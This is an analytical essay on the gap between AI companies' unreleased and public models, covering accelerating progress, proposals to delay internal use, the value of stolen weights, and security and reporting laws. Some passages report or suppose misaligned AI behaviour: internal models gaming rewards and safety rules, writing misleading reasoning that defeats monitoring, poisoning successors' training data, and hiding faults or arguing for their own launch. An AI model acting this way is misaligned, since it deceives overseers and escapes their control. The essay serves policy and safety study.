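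The gap today is the same whichever share is right, but the cause affects how the gap will change. If AI is responsible, each better model can raise the pace again, and the gap at a given lag will keep growing. If the extra computing power is responsible, money and chip supply will limit how much the pace can rise. Even on Cotra's account, the faster pace does not sustain itself automatically, because AI has to help more and more just to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The details of METR's analysis are redacted too.

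### Google and OpenAI on their own pace

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the company's trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, by contrast, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in Google's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. The October account is more useful for estimating the gap because it compares measured progress with a trend, but it is still a company's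 description of itself, with no outside study like METR's to support it.

If Google's pace is steady, its gap depends only on its lag and on any unreleased step, so METR's ratio for Anthropic should not be used to calculate Google's gap. It should not be used for OpenAI either. Mowshowitz considers METR's result consistent with what OpenAI has been saying about its own research, but OpenAI's pace can't be calculated from those statements.

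### Staff testimony

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published on 24 November, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some people in and around the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

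The sources worried most about control. Models trained by reinforcement learning get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the most advanced internal models showed less of their reasoning, and some wrote misleading reasoning. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

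The number of sources is good evidence that the worry is widespread and that stronger unreleased models exist. Evidence from outside the interviews also supports the existence of these models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

The size of the gap is harder to establish. "Far more powerful" is imprecise, and a model that excels at mathematics may be only a little ahead elsewhere. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Staff may also be describing the effects of extra computing power as well as better weights. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary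 customers do. Some of what looks like a better model could therefore be the same sort of model given far longer to work.

The testimony is consistent with the arithmetic. At 28 points a year, a three-month lag leaves a gap of 7 points, more than any single release has added to the public record since o1-mini in September 2024. People who used a model with that lead every day could reasonably call it far more powerful, even if the company had made no secret breakthrough. But they might describe a lead of 4 or 12 points the same way.

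### Should companies hold models back?

In the second part of the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed requiring AI companies to wait before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. According to Patel, the wait could start at 60 to 90 days and later become much longer. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #197* that this requirement is one of five parts of the legislation Amodei wants.

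The wait would slow the pace, r, by delaying AI's contribution to the next model. It would not directly affect the lag, because a company could obey the rule and still keep the model from the public for as long as it liked.

Under Patel's amendment, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. If a company finished a model on 1 January and needed 30 days to build safeguards, Amodei's rule would let its researchers start using the model in March or at the beginning of April. Patel's would make them wait until the start of May, and every extra week before release would delay their use of the model by a week. Companies could still keep a model private, but then they couldn't use it to build the next one. They could also release models that refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for that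 research before the company could.

Patel mainly argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let strangers use a model, it should trust that model even less to build the next generation. A misaligned model could poison training data or leave security holes for its successors. Patel also thinks companies will become more secretive if nobody stops them, because a public launch takes classifiers, legal work, and training in skills such as making slides, none of which helps the company's own research.

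*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project written about four months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, reaches a similar view for different reasons. It argues that the AI a company uses to automate its research will shape the goals of the AI it releases later. By the time anyone tests that later model for release, it may be able to hide its faults or argue for its own launch, so it is better to intervene before internal use. Delaying public release also gives the public and governments less time to react and leaves the strongest AI in fewer hands. The essay tentatively recommends that nobody delay a public release without also slowing development and internal use, and says Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

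The essay's author worries that some safety laws could backfire by delaying releases while internal use continues. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, for example, both attach duties to public deployment.

The first argument for holding models back is that it limits misuse. A determined user may get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon, and the company cannot take that help back. Delaying public release also gives defenders time to use the stronger model first. The essay says delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it gives two reasons to doubt that the benefit lasts. Public use also teaches people about the risks, and a long delay followed by a sudden large release could leave society less prepared than a series of small releases.

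A second reason is that release helps competitors. They can use the model for their own research or train their models on its answers, which shortens the leader's head start and speeds everyone up. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing early, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Blocking requests for help with frontier AI research would reduce the harm, if the block works.

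Both proposals also need a definition of AI-driven self-improvement, which nobody has settled. Lorica asks what would count and what an independent evaluation would require. When AI writes most of a company's code, an inspector would have to decide whether an AI that fixes a bug in the training software is building its own successor.

The Mythos delay offers some evidence for each side. It gave partners a head start on fixing their software and gave Anthropic time to build its classifiers, both of which help protect against misuse. But Anthropic's staff kept using the model throughout, so the delay didn't slow whatever help the model gave them in building the next one.

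## What a thief would gain from an unreleased model

The gap between a company's internal and public models shows what its customers are missing, but it is a poor guide to what a thief would gain, because the thief doesn't have the public model's weights either. Launching a closed model shows everyone what it can do, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Someone who copied them the day after launch would still gain a frontier model that runs without the company's safeguards or monitoring, which no customer gets.

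RAND's report on protecting model weights (2024) left out models that anyone can download, because guarding particular copies of them has no value once they are public. According to RAND, closed weights are worth stealing because they embody everything that went into training, including computing power, data and improvements in method. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas RAND put the computing cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

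The value of a stolen model depends on how far it exceeds anything the thief could otherwise run, and on how long the thief would have had to wait to run something as good:

lead = M − A

time to match = (M − A) / r

M is the stolen model's ECI score, A is the score of the best model the thief could otherwise run, and r is the rate at which A rises. The stolen model's lead, M − A, shrinks in a straight line to zero, so its total over time is half the initial lead multiplied by the time A takes to reach M. The total is measured in point-months, where one point-month is a lead of one ECI point for one month. It is only a rough guide because it treats every point as equally useful, while in hacking a small rise in skill can decide whether an attack works at all.

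### What the thief could run anyway

Many thieves could use an open-weight model instead of stealing an unreleased one. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Seven months earlier it had estimated the lag at about three months.

At 14 points a year, a four-month lag would equal a gap of 4.7 points, and an 8-point gap would equal a lag of almost seven months. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level and an open model matching it, while the gap compares the best open and closed models available on the same day. The two measures would agree if progress followed a straight line, but it comes in steps as models launch.

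Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, shows that an open model's score gap can grow while its time lag stays the same. It scores 151.0 in Epoch AI's September table. The first closed model to score that high was Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days earlier, so K2.6 lagged by five months. On its launch day, K2.6 was about 7.5 points below the best closed model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points, but the lag was still five months.

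Closed models were also improving unusually fast. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the public record rose by 11.4 points, a rate of 21 points a year. At that pace, it would rise by 7 points in four months.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of them in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models, so open models may be catching up. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when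 it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a company progresses steadily at 14 points a year and its best internal model is two months ahead of the public frontier. The internal model is then 2.3 points above the best public model. Open-weight models are 8 points below the public frontier, so a thief who was limited to them would gain 10.3 points by stealing the internal model.

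In the second case, the unreleased model is 6.6 points ahead of the public frontier, as o1-mini was at its launch. The table compares both cases with stealing the best released model, assuming that open-weight models also gain 14 points a year.

| Stolen model | Lead over open-weight models | Months until they match it | Point-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best released closed model | 8.0 | 6.9 | 27 |
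| Unreleased, two months ahead | 10.3 | 8.9 | 46 |
| Unreleased, 6.6 points ahead | 14.6 | 12.5 | 91 |

In the steady case, the model being unreleased accounts for less than a quarter of the thief's lead and two of the nine months it lasts. Its share of the point-months is higher, at 40%, because the extra points make the lead both bigger and longer. If open-weight models took only four months to match the public frontier, as Epoch AI's average lag suggests, the model being unreleased would account for two months out of six. A thief who could get only the released model would still have most of the benefit.

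After a large step, the unreleased part accounts for 45% of the lead and 70% of the point-months. The theft is worth about twice as much as in the steady case.

These shares depend heavily on the thief. A thief whose own model already matches the public frontier gains capability only from what is unreleased. In the steady case, the unreleased lead is 2.3 points and lasts two months, which is worth about 2 point-months. After the large step, the lead is 6.6 points and lasts almost six months, which is worth about 19 point-months, or eight times as much. Large unreleased steps therefore matter most to thieves who are already close to the frontier.

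Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would have scored about 160 on the public index, by the rough estimate given earlier. When Anthropic's staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, the best public model scored 156.2 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2. A thief who got the full model that day would have led open-weight models by about 12 points and the best public model by about 4. GPT-5.5 Pro eliminated the lead over public models on 23 April, but the thief would still have been 9 points ahead of the open-weight Kimi K2.6, because OpenAI had not published GPT-5.5 Pro's weights.

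At 14 points a year, open-weight models would take about ten months to close the 12-point gap and would reach Mythos Preview's level around the end of 2026. In April, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, gave an average date of 15 December 2026 for an open-source model that capable. Their 90% range ran from May 2026 to May 2028, so the close agreement between the two estimates is partly luck.

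### How long past leads lasted

The same table shows roughly how long closed models stayed ahead of open-weight ones. On central scores, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4, in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 130 days. The full o1 stayed ahead for about seven months, until Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, and GPT-5 stayed ahead for about eight. The error bars overlap in most of these comparisons, so the dates could be off by months.

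GPT-4 and o1-preview were both large steps, but their leads lasted very different lengths of time. When o1-preview came out, it was 6.8 points above the best open-weight model, a gap that would take almost six months to close at 14 points a year. DeepSeek closed it in a little over four months. GPT-4's lead came largely from an expensive training run, whereas o1-preview's came from a method that others could apply fairly cheaply to models they already had. Two cases aren't enough to establish a rule, but they suggest that a lead based on an idea others can copy shrinks faster than the worked case assumes.

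Rivals also learned from the launch of o1-preview that the method worked. If a thief had copied o1-preview two months before launch, and DeepSeek had still needed 130 days after launch to match it, the thief's lead would have lasted more than six months. Rivals can't study a model's behaviour or learn from its success before launch, so secrecy delays when they start catching up.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In one well-known leak, Meta's LLaMA spread online in early March 2023. In July Meta published Llama 2, whose largest version scores about 4 points higher than the largest LLaMA. The leaked weights were therefore the best that outsiders could run for a little over four months.

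### What makes an unreleased copy more valuable

Companies keep versions of their models that they would never sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which staff use for research. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, also lists models that researchers have trained to cheat or deceive so that they can study the behaviour, and models trained further on sensitive material, such as biological data, to find out how dangerous they could become.

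A helpful-only version would save a thief some work, and a version with extra training might have dangerous skills that the ordinary model lacks. Companies also make such variants of released models, so the variants might be worth stealing even when the newest model is only slightly ahead of the public one.

A stolen model could also speed up the thief's own research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which describes a fictional race between a leading American AI company and China, estimates that stealing the company's model Agent-1 would let China do AI research almost 50% faster. It attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so the overall pace would rise by about a quarter. At that pace, a developer that would have gained 7 points over six months would gain 8.75, and it would keep the extra 1.75 points after the stolen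 model was out of date.

Releasing the model reduces this benefit because a developer can then get much of the same help by paying for access. Some of the benefit remains if the company blocks foreign customers or trains the public model to refuse to help with AI research. A thief with the weights can also run as many copies as its chips allow.

A stolen hacking model is worth more while its victims are unprepared. A thief who had Mythos Preview on 24 February would have had six weeks to search important software for flaws before Anthropic's partners got the model to help fix them. That head start matters more than it once did because, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a vulnerability and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The advantage would fade over the weeks or months after a launch as defenders repaired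 their systems.

### What makes it less valuable

A copy taken a few weeks before launch may lack skills that the model gains late in training. A thief with a strong research team could add them, but a team that good probably has a fairly capable model already, so it would gain less from the theft.

Running the model takes computing power. At RAND's price, $1 million would buy 200 billion tokens, which is plenty for a criminal group planning a few attacks. But that price assumes efficient commercial servers and predates reasoning models, which generate far more tokens per answer. Frontier weights also take up terabytes and need data-centre chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, so a thief with only consumer hardware might do better to wait for one of those.

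States can afford more computing power, but they also want to do more with the model. *AI 2027* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 12% in 2026. After the theft in that scenario, China's leading developer has to scramble to get the stolen model running efficiently.

The victim will also replace the model within months, while the thief's copy stays as it was. This matters less than it seems, because a successor that remains closed doesn't change the stolen model's lead over the open-weight models the thief could otherwise use. But defenders can use the successor to find flaws first, and a rival developer who stole the old model is behind again.

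After a model launches, other developers can train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. The copy is usually imperfect, but making it requires no access to the weights. Distillation reduces the value of stealing any closed model by helping open-weight developers catch up. The reduction is smaller for an unreleased model, because outsiders can't start distilling it until it launches.

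Training methods may be the most important alternative to weights as a target for theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the two. Stolen weights give a thief a capability to use immediately, but a training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, so some methods are worth more than any single model. The report found that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

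A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. It is also useful only until a better technique replaces it or others discover it independently, a period Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its shelf life. The method behind o1 had a long shelf life. If OpenAI already had it by November 2023, someone who stole it then could have had a 14-month head start on DeepSeek's open-weight equivalent.

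### Would a thief wait for a better model?

RAND treats the threat as starting before release. Its recommendations cover models during training, research, internal deployment and public use, as well as copies that other organisations run on their own computers. The right level of protection depends on how dangerous a model is, and RAND suggests that companies could apply strong protection by default to models they have not yet assessed, which would include many new checkpoints.

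RAND also notes that a model serving the public usually has to be online all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A launch may therefore make the weights harder to protect, although they are then worth less to a thief.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese intelligence believes in mid-2026 that it can steal the company's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company would notice and improve its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a stronger model, at the risk that better security locks them out. They decide to wait. In early 2027 the company finishes Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and decides not to release it. China steals it in February. Russia also waits, but for too long, and fails to steal a model.

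The company had already released Agent-1 when China considered stealing it. In the scenario, a released model whose weights are secret is therefore worth a major intelligence operation, and an unreleased one is worth more.

In the worked cases, waiting makes sense only if the thief expects a step or an acceleration. If the company and the thief's alternatives progress at the same steady pace, a theft next month gives the same lead as a theft now, and waiting gives the company time to improve its security. If a theft after a large step is worth 91 point-months and an ordinary theft is worth 46, waiting for a step that is certain to happen is worthwhile as long as the chance of success falls by less than about half.

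The thief also has to know that a step has happened. In *AI 2027*, China has spies inside the company who know what Agent-2 can do. A thief without such sources could wait for the launch announcement and then try to steal the released model's weights. If the launch came two months after the step, the lead over open-weight models would have shrunk from 14.6 points to 12.3. The thief would still get about 70% of the original point-months.

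A thief may not be able to time the theft precisely anyway. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, adapts RAND's categories of attacker and describes typical operations by leading state groups as lasting a year and the most ambitious as lasting several. The best public model typically stays the best for about seven weeks. A state that spends a year preparing can hardly aim at one checkpoint, so it would choose a company and take the best model available when it got the chance.

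In that case, the value of rare steps has to be averaged over time. Suppose a step as large as o1-mini's occurs once every two years and stays unreleased for three months. A thief who succeeds at a random moment has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Those three months account for 22% of the expected value of a theft for a thief limited to open-weight models, and more than half for one whose own model matches the public frontier. The schedule is invented, but the contrast between the two thieves would remain with other plausible numbers.

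### When security and reporting duties begin

RAND grades security from level 1 to level 5. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 should stop most operations by state-sponsored groups. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3.

The essay finds that company policies rarely require stronger security for internal models than for public ones. An exception is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires additional safety and security controls during development if a model has reached "Critical" capability in an area such as hacking, or if OpenAI forecasts that it will, whether or not OpenAI releases the model. The rule can therefore cover a checkpoint saved during training. It does not cover models that are more dangerous than any public model but still below the Critical threshold, and the essay finds that OpenAI describes the extra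 security vaguely or not at all.

The essay proposes that companies give stronger security to every internal model that poses more risk than their best public one, with roughly level 4 protection as a minimum. Companies would keep an inventory of internal models, including variants, and automatically sort them to decide which need full testing. Starting with these models is practical because protecting a few disrupts less of a company's work and lets the company learn from the attempt before extending it to everything else.

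That order makes sense for dangerous variants and for large steps. Relaxing protection at launch would be a mistake, because in the steady case a thief gets more than three-quarters of the lead from the released model. For general capability, strong security should last until open-weight models have caught up, which for GPT-4 took 16 months after launch.

The main laws require risks to be assessed and reported at several stages. The table follows Kwon and Casper's analysis of the law as of January 2026.

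| Law | Before release | When internal use begins or grows | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that covers internal use | A risk review before "extensive" internal use, and confidential summaries every three months | A public transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration with the state before developing a frontier model there | As in California | As in California |
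| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessment throughout the model's life, and reports of serious incidents | The Act probably applies once a company puts a system into service for its own use | A detailed report on the model |

Neither American law defines "extensive" use, so a company can treat a model as still in research while more and more staff rely on it. The laws also let companies decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A model that improves quickly in the last weeks of training could become much more valuable to a thief before the next scheduled report.

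It is unclear when the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to an internal model. The rules refer to placing a model on the market, but the Act's preamble treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models in internal use, because staff normally use them with tools and company data. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, but commercial AI development should not qualify.

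Even if the law covers a model, regulators learn less about it before launch. Companies owe the EU a detailed model report when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly get the company's general description of its safety and security procedures. California and New York receive summaries of the risks, without the underlying test results, and have no independent way to check them.

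A company may have to report the theft of a model. The EU code requires its signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches at any point in a model's life, even if they never release the model. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's register lists the companies that develop frontier models but not the models they have, so a regulator could first learn that a model exists from the report of its theft.
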